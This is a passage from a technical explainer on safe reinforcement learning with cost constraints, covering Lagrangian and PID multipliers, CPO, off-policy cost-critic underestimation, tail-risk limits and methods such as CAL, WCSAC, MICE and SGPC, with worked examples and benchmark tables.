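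The division by $1+\lambda$ comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). Without it, a large multiplier would cause a large change to the network, which can destabilise learning. The paper uses separate critics for reward and cost because $\lambda$ may change quickly, and a single critic trained on reward minus weighted cost would be out of date after every change.

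The measured cost is unbiased but noisy. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 6.7, so part of each change in the multiplier is due to chance.

A fixed penalty would avoid all this, but the right size is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

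### Why the multiplier lags, and the PID remedy

The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, so it grows while the cost is over the limit, even when the cost is already falling. As a simple example, suppose that pursuing reward raises the episode cost by 2 per iteration and a multiplier of $\lambda$ lowers it by $4\lambda$, so a multiplier of 0.5 would hold the cost steady. The cost starts at the limit of 25 and the multiplier at 0.

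With a step size of 0.01, the cost climbs to 35 over eight iterations before the multiplier reaches about 0.5. The cost then starts to fall, but the multiplier keeps growing because the cost is still over the limit. When the cost gets back to 25, after about 16 iterations, the multiplier is at 1.0, twice the value needed. The cost drops to 15, the multiplier slowly shrinks, and the cycle repeats about every 31 iterations.

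Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the tasks they tried from Safety Gym, a suite in which simulated robots move to goals or press buttons among hazards. They recognised the pattern from integral controllers in control engineering, which react only to accumulated error. Increasing the multiplier's step size shrank the oscillations and eventually removed them, but the multiplier then swung between extremes in response to noise, and the robots earned less reward.

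Their remedy is a PID controller, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It calculates the multiplier from three quantities:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta = \hat J_c - d$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running sum of excesses, floored at zero, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last iteration, or zero if the cost has fallen. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the ordinary multiplier.

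The proportional term makes the multiplier respond immediately when the cost rises or falls. In the small model, adding $K_P = 0.1$ to the existing $K_I = 0.01$ limits the peak cost to 28.8, after four iterations, and the cost then settles back to 25 without dropping below it. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost exceeds the limit. If the cost has risen from 20 to 24 and $K_D$ is also 0.1, the multiplier is $-0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3$, while an ordinary multiplier that started at zero would still be zero.

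On a task with a 12-jointed walking robot, adding the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and kept returns fairly high over a wide range of $K_I$ values. The term also reduced the total excess cost during training on all four tasks in that comparison, unless $K_I$ was so large that the integral term dominated.

PID control may help less when the ordinary multiplier is well tuned. *Saute RL* (2022) compares the two on top of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, and reports no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without it.

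The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the multiplier has to be ten times larger to have the same effect, and a step size that worked before changes it too slowly. Stooke and colleagues solve this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With that change, training ran almost identically when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

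### Limiting the step in cost and in distance

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, doesn't wait for the cost to exceed the limit. At each update it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \bar A_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{\bar A_c(\pi)}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta .$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy. The terms $\bar A_r(\pi)$ and $\bar A_c(\pi)$ are averages of its reward and cost advantages, $A_r^{\pi_k}$ and $A_c^{\pi_k}$, over the states it visited and the actions that $\pi$ would choose there.

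The first constraint limits the new policy's predicted discounted cost, which is the cost just measured, $J_c(\pi_k)$, plus the expected change. Suppose the measured cost is 20, the limit is 25 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A candidate policy whose actions have an average cost advantage of 0.04 has a predicted cost of $20 + 0.04/(1 - 0.99) = 24$ and is allowed. At an average of 0.06, the step is too long because the predicted cost is 26.

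The second constraint keeps the new policy close to the old one by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them to at most $\delta$. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. The policies that satisfy this constraint form the trust region.

CPO needs this second constraint because its prediction is a surrogate, an approximation that is easier to compute than the real quantity. The surrogate averages over states that the current policy visited, but the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Computing the new policy's true cost without running it would require off-policy evaluation, which Achiam and colleagues set out to avoid. The surrogate matches the true cost in value and slope at the current policy, so it is accurate for small steps and less accurate for larger ones. The method's recent successors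 keep this design. For example, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates that use only samples from the current policy.

CPO approximates the reward and cost as linear functions and the KL divergence as a quadratic, which makes the problem quick to solve. It then checks the proposed step against constraints estimated from samples and shortens the step until it satisfies them. If no step in the trust region can satisfy the cost limit, CPO uses that update only to reduce the cost.

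CPO also uses a Lagrange multiplier, but calculates it afresh at every update, so past excesses don't carry over. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with an ordinary accumulating multiplier, giving both the same trust region. On several simulated robots, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it near there. With the accumulating multiplier, the policy usually became safe eventually, but the cost overshot or undershot the limit on the way. In one task, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked before the multiplier grew enough to bring it down. Starting the multiplier very high, at 1,000, kept the policy safe in two simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

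### What the worst-case bound is worth

Achiam and colleagues prove that an update that solves the problem above satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s \Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big| .$$

The quantity $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, caused by switching policies. A value of 1 is not extreme, because it requires only one state where the new policy moves 5% of its probability to an action that costs 20 more in the long run.

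With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the second term is

$$\frac{0.1414 \times 0.99 \times 1}{0.0001} \approx 1{,}400 .$$

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Every policy, even one that is unsafe at every step, therefore satisfies a guarantee that its cost will stay within 1,400 of the limit.

A smaller trust region tightens the bound but shortens each step. Because $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, the excess that the bound allows is roughly proportional to $\delta$. Reducing that excess from 1,400 to 1 would need a $\delta$ of about 0.000007, which makes every step about 37 times shorter. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is guaranteed to satisfy the cost limit, by adding to the cost constraint a penalty for distance from the current policy. They replaced it with the trust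 region because the penalty is so steep for discount factors near 1 that the steps might be very small.

The bound is still useful as a design guide because it shows that the possible error vanishes as the step shrinks and grows quickly with the length of the horizon. An engineer could not use its value in a safety case, though, because even the loose version assumes exact averages and an exact solution, which a real run does not have.

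So the case for CPO depends on how it performs, and Achiam and colleagues themselves recommend a safety margin. In most of their experiments, they increased each step's cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Constraining this larger cost almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

### What old data does to these updates

If an engineer feeds a replay buffer into PPO-Lagrangian to save rollouts, the multiplier responds to the average cost of old policies, as in the earlier example in which an already safe policy became more cautious. Doing the same with CPO can give the prediction of the next policy's cost the wrong sign.

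Suppose an agent can go fast or slow in every state. The policy that filled the buffer went fast 20% of the time, the current policy goes fast 50% of the time, and a candidate policy would go fast 60% of the time. Under the current policy, the cost advantage is +0.1 for going fast and −0.1 for going slow. The current policy's discounted cost is 24, and the limit is 25.

The candidate's average cost advantage is $0.6 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this adds 2 to the cost, so the prediction is 26 and CPO should reject the step. Code that treats the stored actions as fresh weights them by the candidate's probability divided by the current policy's, although they occur with the frequencies of the old policy. Its average is

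$$0.2 \times \frac{0.6}{0.5} \times 0.1 - 0.8 \times \frac{0.4}{0.5} \times 0.1 = -0.04 .$$

With the old data, the predicted cost is 20 instead of 26, so the unsafe step passes the check. These data contain too many slow actions, which make the candidate look safer than it is.

Kim and Oh (2023), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, rebuild the surrogate for stored data. With $\mu$ for the behaviour policy, $\pi$ for the current policy and $\pi'$ for the candidate, the predicted cost is

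$$J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The denominator is now the action's probability under the policy that chose it. The buffer stores this probability with each transition. In the example, the average becomes $0.2 \times 3 \times 0.1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, the correct value. The first term, $J_c(\pi)$, still comes from fresh rollouts of the current policy. The method therefore uses new data to estimate the current cost and old data to help estimate how a step would change it.

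The ratio corrects the distribution of actions but not of states. Kim and Oh bound the remaining error by a multiple of $D(\mu,\pi')\,D(\pi,\pi')$, where $D$ is the largest difference between two policies in any state. Since the two distances are multiplied, fairly old data add little error if the step from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is small. The bound contains the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ as CPO's, so it too is more useful as a guide to what affects the error than as an estimate of its size.

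Their algorithm follows that guide by shrinking the trust region as the buffer gets older. With their setting of $\delta = 0.001$, the region keeps its full size when the data are fresh. It shrinks to 38% of that size at a KL divergence of 0.001 between the stored and current policies, and to about 8% at 0.01. Learning therefore almost stops when the buffer is very old, which is safer than updating the policy based on a prediction that may be wrong.

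Kim and Oh also replace the limit on average cost with a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. They assume that episode costs are normally distributed, so the CVaR of the worst 12.5% is the mean plus about 1.65 standard deviations. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the CVaR is about 36.

The assumption fails when disasters are rare. For the walking robot that never speeds in 99 episodes and speeds for 500 steps in the hundredth, the formula estimates that the worst 12.5% of episodes average 87 speeding steps, when the true figure is 40. For the worst 1%, it estimates 138, when the true figure is 500. An engineer who cares most about the rarest failures would therefore underestimate their severity.

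To test the new surrogate, Kim and Oh fed stored data into *TRC* (2023), their earlier on-policy method, as if the data were fresh. It broke the constraint more often than the rebuilt method did. Across five simulated tasks with five seeds each, the rebuilt method and a version that limits only the average cost had the fewest total violations and the highest scores, ahead of both on-policy CPO and an off-policy learner with a multiplier. The score is the reward divided by one plus the number of violations.

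On a simple navigation task, increasing the stored data used in each update from 2,000 to 10,000 steps reduced total training violations from 85,211 to 27,951. It also lowered the reward sum from 17.1 to 14.6. Kim and Oh explain that a larger batch gives a more accurate update direction, so the policy becomes safe sooner. Doubling the buffer length from 50,000 to 100,000 steps changed almost nothing.

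### How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with a comparison of algorithms. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple methods with a multiplier matched or outperformed CPO in that comparison, which was surprising given the experiments in the CPO paper.

Later results on the successor to these tasks are consistent with this. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used *OmniSafe*, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, to train each on-policy method for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the average cost of the resulting policies on eight navigation tasks.

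| Task | PPO, no limit | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal 1 | 58.1 | 21.7 | 26.8 | 43.3 |
| Car Goal 2 | 194.2 | 13.8 | 40.0 | 32.7 |
| Car Button 1 | 374.0 | 55.5 | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| Car Button 2 | 312.6 | 47.9 | 20.4 | 48.6 |
| Point Goal 1 | 55.7 | 25.8 | 23.0 | 28.8 |
| Point Goal 2 | 159.3 | 41.2 | 26.0 | 40.8 |
| Point Button 1 | 152.5 | 20.8 | 31.2 | 40.0 |
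| Point Button 2 | 166.6 | 33.7 | 25.1 | 48.9 |
| Average | 184.1 | 32.6 | 28.7 | 40.1 |

All three constrained methods cut the cost sharply, but PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on only three of the eight tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian on two and CPO on none. Some of the misses were very small, and the results varied a lot: on Point Goal 1, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 25.8 had a standard deviation of 35. The methods did better on six tasks with a speed limit, where the two Lagrangian methods each exceeded the limit on only one task. On-policy data let a learner measure its cost directly, but it can still fail to bring that cost down to the limit.

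Enforcing the safety constraint also greatly reduced reward on the harder tasks. On Point Button 1, the three constrained methods scored between 4.0 and 6.9, compared with 27.0 for unconstrained PPO.

Part of the remaining error comes from the critics. Fresh rollouts correct the measured cost, but the cost advantages still depend on the critics' learned estimates. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that these estimates were consistently too low in both CPO and the PID method.

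Off-policy learners are attractive because they need fewer steps. In Ji and colleagues' tests without a cost limit, SAC scored 11,489 on a running task after a million steps, compared with 3,507 for PPO, although PPO did better on a swimming task. OmniSafe also includes versions of SAC, TD3 and the related DDPG with a multiplier on cost, and its *Off-Policy Algorithms* adds PID versions of all three. However, Li and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of the OmniSafe benchmark as evidence that off-policy methods struggle to meet cost limits, both during and after data collection.

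*Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-Policy* reaches the opposite conclusion after testing six modern off-policy algorithms in 30 environments. It reports that they are safer than on-policy methods at the same level of performance, and argues that a learner that needs fewer samples has fewer opportunities to do damage.

An on-policy learner can keep to a per-episode cost limit and still accumulate more total cost during training than an off-policy learner that breaks it. Suppose the limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode. An on-policy learner that averages 25 and needs 10 million steps to master a task accumulates a total cost of 250,000. An off-policy learner that breaks the limit throughout, averaging 60, but needs only 1 million steps accumulates 60,000. If the cost represents wear on a gearbox, the off-policy run is better. If the limit is the most that people near the robot can tolerate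 in any one session, only the on-policy run is acceptable.

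## Estimating safety cost from a replay buffer

An off-policy learner can keep exceeding its cost limit because its cost critic underestimates cost, which makes the Lagrange multiplier fall while the policy is still unsafe. The policy is trained to choose actions with low predicted cost, so it tends to choose those whose cost the critic underestimates, and the critic's errors do not average out.

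### How minimising a noisy estimate lowers it

Suppose a robot can choose between two actions, each with a true expected total cost of 10. The critic estimates each cost as 8 or 12 with equal chance, so each estimate is right on average. A policy that minimises cost picks the action with the lower estimate. Both estimates are 12 a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one is 8, so the average estimate for the chosen action is

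$$\tfrac14 \times 12 + \tfrac34 \times 8 = 9 .$$

The true cost of that action is still 10. If the limit is 9.5 and the multiplier's step size is 0.01, the multiplier falls by 0.005 per update on average, when it should rise by 0.005.

The same thing happens with any noise $\epsilon$ that averages zero for each action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \big(Q_c(s,a) + \epsilon(a)\big)\big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_c(s,a) .$$

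The minimum on the left is never larger than the noisy estimate for the action with the lowest true cost, and that estimate is right on average. The gap grows with the number of actions and the amount of noise. In the example, the expected minimum is 8.5 with three actions, and 8 with two actions whose estimates are each 6 or 14. Off-policy learning tends to be noisier because the critic must often estimate costs for actions that are rare in the buffer.

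Bootstrapping, which means training the critic on its own predictions for the next state, spreads the error. The target for the cost critic is $c + \gamma\,Q_c(s', \tilde a')$, and the policy chose $\tilde a'$ partly because its estimated cost is low. If every state adds an underestimate of 1, the total underestimate at $\gamma = 0.99$ settles at $0.99/0.01 = 99$. Real errors are smaller, since the policy also pursues reward and new data correct some of the estimates. But the robot has to take the underestimated action to collect those data, and 1,000 new transitions make up only 1% of a buffer of 100,000.

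Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that errors in estimated cost do more harm than errors in estimated reward. If a critic overestimates the reward of every action by 1, the best action still ranks first. But the multiplier rises when the estimated cost is above a fixed limit and falls when it is below, so an error of 1 can move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

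They tested this on SAC-Lagrangian, which is SAC with a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and took the average discounted cost as the true value. On both example tasks, the cost critic's estimates were far too low and the policy complied poorly with the cost limit.

### Adding a margin for disagreement

SAC trains two reward critics and uses the lower value, because a policy that maximises reward favours actions whose reward is overestimated. Reusing this code for the cost critic makes the underestimation of cost worse. In the example, taking the lower of two independent estimates for each action reduces the expected minimum from 9 to 8.25, while taking the higher one raises it to 10.25.

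Wu and colleagues use a larger group of cost critics, called an ensemble, and add a margin where its members disagree:

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, Q_c^i(s,a) + k \cdot \text{std}_i\, Q_c^i(s,a) .$$

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. In the example, averaging two critics without a margin ($k = 0$) gives an expected minimum of 9.25, which is still below the limit of 9.5. Setting $k = 0.5$ raises it to 9.75, which is above the limit, so the multiplier moves in the right direction on average.

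The margin helps only where the critics disagree. They all learn from the same data and differ only in their initial weights, so they can share an error. On a button-pressing task called PointButton2, the upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare there, which made them hard to learn.

### Keeping the policy near the limit

A margin also rules out some policies that are really safe. Wu and colleagues try to shrink it by keeping the policy close to the limit, so that data accumulate there and the critics come to agree. They use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual objective. If $U$ is the average of $Q_c^{\text{UCB}}$ under the current policy and $\omega$ is the weight of the penalty, the policy maximises

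$$\mathbb{E}[Q_r] - \lambda\,(U - d) - \frac{\omega}{2}\,(U - d)^2$$

as long as $\lambda + \omega(U - d)$ is positive, and reward alone otherwise. For the policy's gradient, this amounts to replacing the multiplier with

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \omega\,(U - d)\big) .$$

Suppose the limit is 25, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\omega = 10$. The weight on cost is 1.5 at an estimate of 25.1, 0.2 at 24.97, and 0 at 24.95 or below. The extra term works like the proportional term of a PID controller, but it responds to the critic's estimate instead of a measured cost. Without the margin in $U$, it would respond quickly to an estimate that is too low.

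The combined method is called Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL). Wu and colleagues tested it on button-pressing and box-pushing tasks from Safety Gym and on simulated running robots. For the robots, they set the limit at half the speed that unconstrained PPO reached after a million steps. They used six cost critics for Safety Gym and four for the running tasks, and set $k$ to 0.5 on every task but one. The penalty weight was 10 for most tasks but 100 or 1,000 for three of the running robots.

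CAL's average reward over six seeds was about as high as that of the best on-policy method on each task after 5 million steps, except on several Safety Gym tasks where one on-policy method earned more. CAL needed far fewer samples. None of the five on-policy methods met the safety limit on every task. When data were scarce, CAL also did better than three off-policy baselines, including SAC with a PID multiplier.

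Some of this advantage could have come from more computation, because CAL made 20 updates per environment step on most tasks and the baselines made fewer. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the baselines up to 20 updates per step on two tasks. This improved their rewards but not their compliance with the limit. That result is expected given the bias, since more updates on the same data give the policy more chances to exploit the critic's errors.

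Removing the margin ($k = 0$) caused many more violations, and on two button tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Removing the squared penalty caused severe oscillations.

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on an advertising platform, where a bidding policy had to maximise advertisers' payments while meeting each advertiser's target return. The policy could change only once a week, after 51.2 million new records. In the fourth week, CAL brought in normalised payments of 226 and missed the target 17.3% of the time. The next best of the five methods brought in 96 and missed it 19.5% of the time. A failure rate of 17% would be unacceptable if the constraint protected people.

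### Limiting the worst episodes

Even a perfect estimate of average cost can hide frequent violations. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example. At each step, the agent either moves, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays, which gives neither. The cost limit is 1.95 per episode. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit.

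Their method, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), instead limits the conditional value at risk, as Kim and Oh's does, for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. One network predicts the mean cost $Q_c$ and another the variance $V_c$. Under the same assumption of normally distributed costs, the tail cost is

$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V_c(s,a)} ,$$

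where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor before the square root is 1.755 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0 for $\alpha = 1$, which brings back the ordinary limit on average cost. The tail cost $\Gamma_\alpha$ replaces the mean in both the policy update and the multiplier update.

In the two-step example, the worst 10% of episodes under the 0.9 policy all have a safety cost of 2, so the policy violates a limit of 1.95 on the average cost of that tail. An agent that always moves on the first step and moves on the second with probability 0.095 meets the limit exactly, but it earns 1.095 on average instead of 1.8.

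The variance in WCSAC describes how much the cost varies from one episode to the next, which can remain large however much data the learner has. The disagreement between critics in CAL, by contrast, comes from a lack of data and should shrink as data accumulate. WCSAC's margin therefore accounts for episodes with unusually high cost but does not separately account for the critic's errors.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticises WCSAC for setting its multiplier from the critic's estimate of the tail cost. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. Suppose the limit is 25 and the critic predicts a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. The estimated tail cost at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 23.8, so the multiplier falls. If the true mean is 20 and the true standard deviation is 8, the true tail cost is 34.

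The normal distribution can introduce another error by underestimating the cost, as Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) warn in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, a later version of the work. They add a quantile critic, which learns the cost at many percentiles without assuming a shape for the distribution. Li and colleagues also use quantile critics in their exploration method.

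*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) evaluates WCSAC on measured costs rather than the critic's estimates, using 100 evaluation episodes and a cost limit of 25. With $\alpha = 0.1$, WCSAC kept the tail within the limit on all three seeds for two running robots, but not for two others. The failures could have come from the critic or from a multiplier that was too small for those two tasks, but not from faulty adaptation, because the multiplier was fixed at 5. The measured tail is also uncertain because the worst 10% of 100 episodes is only ten episodes.

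### Remembering unsafe states

Fresh data alone does not remove the bias that Gao and colleagues found in CPO and the PID method. They measured the bias against the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy.

The critic's errors do harm through the cost advantages when it predicts almost as low a cost for dangerous states as for safe ones. If it underestimated every state's cost by the same amount, every action's advantage would shift equally and the ranking of actions would not change.

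Gao and colleagues therefore add cost only near states that have already proved unsafe. Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the previous iteration's policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest states in memory and computes a remembered cost from their distances $\ell_i$:

$$c^{\text{mem}}(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}\,, \qquad \xi = 0.001 .$$

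If all ten neighbours are at a distance of 0.01, the remembered cost is about 3.0. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. (MICE then normalises these values.) The critic's target becomes

$$y_c = c + \beta\, c^{\text{mem}} + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a') .$$

The weight $\beta$ changes with the critic's measured bias $b_n$, the estimate minus the discounted cost in recent rollouts. With a step size $\eta$, the update is

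$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\Big(0,\; \gamma^n \Big(\beta_n - \frac{\eta\, b_n}{c^{\text{mem}}}\Big)\Big) .$$

If the critic's estimate is 2 too low, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the remembered cost is 1, the expression in the inner brackets is 0.2 higher than $\beta_n$. The factor $\gamma^n$ shrinks the added cost toward zero, which Gao and colleagues need for their proof that the estimates converge to the true values. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is 0.37 at the 100th update and below 0.01 at the 500th. Taken literally, the formula does this even if the critic's estimate is still too low.

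Gao and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with six seeds, on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less often than the methods it extends, with similar or higher reward, and its measured bias approached zero. Taking the higher estimate from two cost critics also reduced the underestimation, but by less. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks. If the two critics always made the same errors, taking the higher estimate would not change the expected minimum of 9 in the two-action example.

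Replacing the remembered cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered performance, and the policy broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the critic's estimates everywhere without indicating to the policy which states are dangerous.

MICE also tightens CPO's worst-case bound by the total remembered cost that the new policy is expected to incur, but this has little practical value when the bound allows an excess of about 1,400. The memory works best with recent data because a replay buffer full of old accidents would add cost to states the current policy may already handle safely. MICE therefore refills its memory at each iteration and keeps policy updates small.

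### Pulling the policy towards cheaper actions

Even with a good critic, an off-policy policy may cross the limit repeatedly. The multiplier falls while the policy is safe, so reward soon pulls the policy back out. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, add a second multiplier that does not fall. SGPC stands for safety-guiding policy constraint, and it works during policy updates:

1. The algorithm takes a state from the buffer and the action $a$ that the current policy would choose there.
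2. It draws a set of small random corrections $\Delta a$, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds the option of no correction. The set has 16 options for running tasks and 64 for navigation.
3. It selects the correction that minimises $0.1\,\|\Delta a\|_1 + \max\big(0,\; Q_c(s, a+\Delta a) - \hat g - d\big)$, where $\|\Delta a\|_1$ is the total size of the correction and $\hat g$ is an estimate of the critic's bias.
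4. It adds a penalty to the policy's loss, equal to a multiplier $\mu$ times the distance between $a$ and $a + \Delta a$.

If the predicted cost is already within the limit, the best correction is zero and the penalty disappears. The multiplier $\mu$ grows whenever the algorithm finds a useful correction and otherwise stays the same, so the penalty returns at full strength if the policy leaves the safe region. The robot always executes its policy's own action, so SGPC is not a safety filter and the stored action needs no special treatment.

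The bias estimate $\hat g$ is the critic's average prediction over a batch, minus the average discounted cost of the latest episodes. If the critic predicts 18 on average and the episodes cost 24, $\hat g$ is −6, and the algorithm treats a prediction of 20 as 26. The update for the ordinary cost multiplier $\lambda$ uses the critic without this correction, and evaluates $a + \Delta a$ instead of the action the robot will execute. Both choices can keep $\lambda$ too low, so much of the method's safety depends on $\mu$.

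Liu and colleagues tested SGPC with SAC and TD3 on eight tasks, using five seeds and 100 evaluation episodes per seed. The table shows average reward and average cost for the SAC versions, with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with PID | SAC with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 1,618 / 27.9 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,521 / 3.0 | 2,658 / 0.0 |
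| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,128 / 34.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 |
| Walker | 921 / 27.1 | 1,608 / 17.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 / 0.5 | 5,697 / 8.9 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
| Point Goal 1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| Car Goal 1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 34.8 / 23.1 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| Point Button 1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 33.2 / 22.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

SGPC met the limit on every task, while SAC-Lagrangian exceeded it on four, three of them narrowly. On the fourth, the half-cheetah, SAC-Lagrangian's cost had a mean of 195 and a standard deviation of 389, as expected if one of the five trained policies broke the speed limit on almost every step and the other four hardly ever did. An engineer who trained only one policy would probably have missed this failure.

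With a cost limit of 5, plain TD3-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 390 on the hopper, compared with 0.5 for TD3 with SGPC and 0 for SAC with SGPC.

It is unclear how much the bias estimate contributed to these results, because the paper's ablations remove the guided part of the loss, the original part and the distance penalty, but never $\hat g$ alone. Searching more candidates for a low predicted cost could also bring the original bias back, though the experiments show no clear pattern. On the hopper, SAC with SGPC had a cost of 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64 and 1.0 with 1,024.

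### Policies that are too cautious

All these methods can also make a policy too cautious. Wu and colleagues found that a large $k$ can reduce reward, and that a very large squared penalty slows the policy's approach to the true limit. SGPC lost some reward on the navigation tasks. On Car Goal 1, SAC with PID had a reward of 34.8 and a cost of 23.1, which was within the limit, while SGPC had a reward of 31.8 and a cost of 13.0. On Point Goal 1, with a cost limit of 5, SAC with SGPC had a reward of 18.7, while TD3 with PID reached 22.8 and also met the limit.

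The critic's overestimates of cost are harder to correct than its underestimates, because the robot stays away from a route with a high estimated cost and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. When the critic underestimates the cost of a route, the robot takes the route, incurs the cost and records it.

Suppose a route has a true cost of 20 and the limit is 25. The ensemble's mean estimate is also 20, but its standard deviation is 12, so the upper bound with $k = 0.5$ is 26 and the policy avoids the route. A few trips might reduce the standard deviation to 4 and the bound to 22, but the policy never makes those trips because it avoids the route. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem in WCSAC by adding a separate policy that explores uncertain states.

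### Checking the critic against fresh rollouts

An engineer can check whether the critic estimates cost accurately by freezing the policy, running it for a number of episodes and comparing the critic's predictions with the measured cost. Training results alone are ambiguous, because a low reward can occur when the critic overestimates cost or when the task is hard to do safely, and a cost above the limit may be due to a critic that underestimates or a multiplier that adjusts too slowly. The table shows four possible results with a limit of 25, all on the same scale.

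| Critic predicts | Rollouts cost | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | The critic underestimates, so the multiplier falls while the policy is unsafe |
| 40 | 40 | The critic is right, but the multiplier is too low or rises too slowly |
| 24 | 8 | The critic overestimates and the policy is too cautious |
| 8 | 8, with low reward | The critic is right, so the cause may be a multiplier that is still high or too little exploration |

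Only the first and third results are reasons to change the critic, for example by using a larger or smaller $k$. With an ensemble, the mean should be close to the measured cost and the upper bound somewhat above it. Wu and colleagues tracked this gap during training on two tasks and found that it shrank towards zero as the critics' estimates converged.

The critic's predicted cost can be compared with the cost limit only if both use the same discounting. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, which adds up to only about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a critic that predicts 2.5 is correct. If the code compares discounted predictions with the undiscounted limit of 25, the multiplier will not rise until the policy's cost reaches about 250 per episode. WCSAC converts the limit to the discounted scale for this reason.

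The measured cost and the critic's average prediction must also be taken from the same starting states. Suppose every episode begins in an empty hall and the hazards come much later. The discounted cost from the start might be 3, while the critic correctly predicts an average of 10 over all the states in the buffer. SGPC's formula would then give a bias of +7 for a perfect critic, and the algorithm would treat a prediction of 30 as 23, below the limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two averages involve different states and describe $\hat g$ as a heuristic. A cleaner check compares the measured cost with the critic's predictions at the start of the same episodes.

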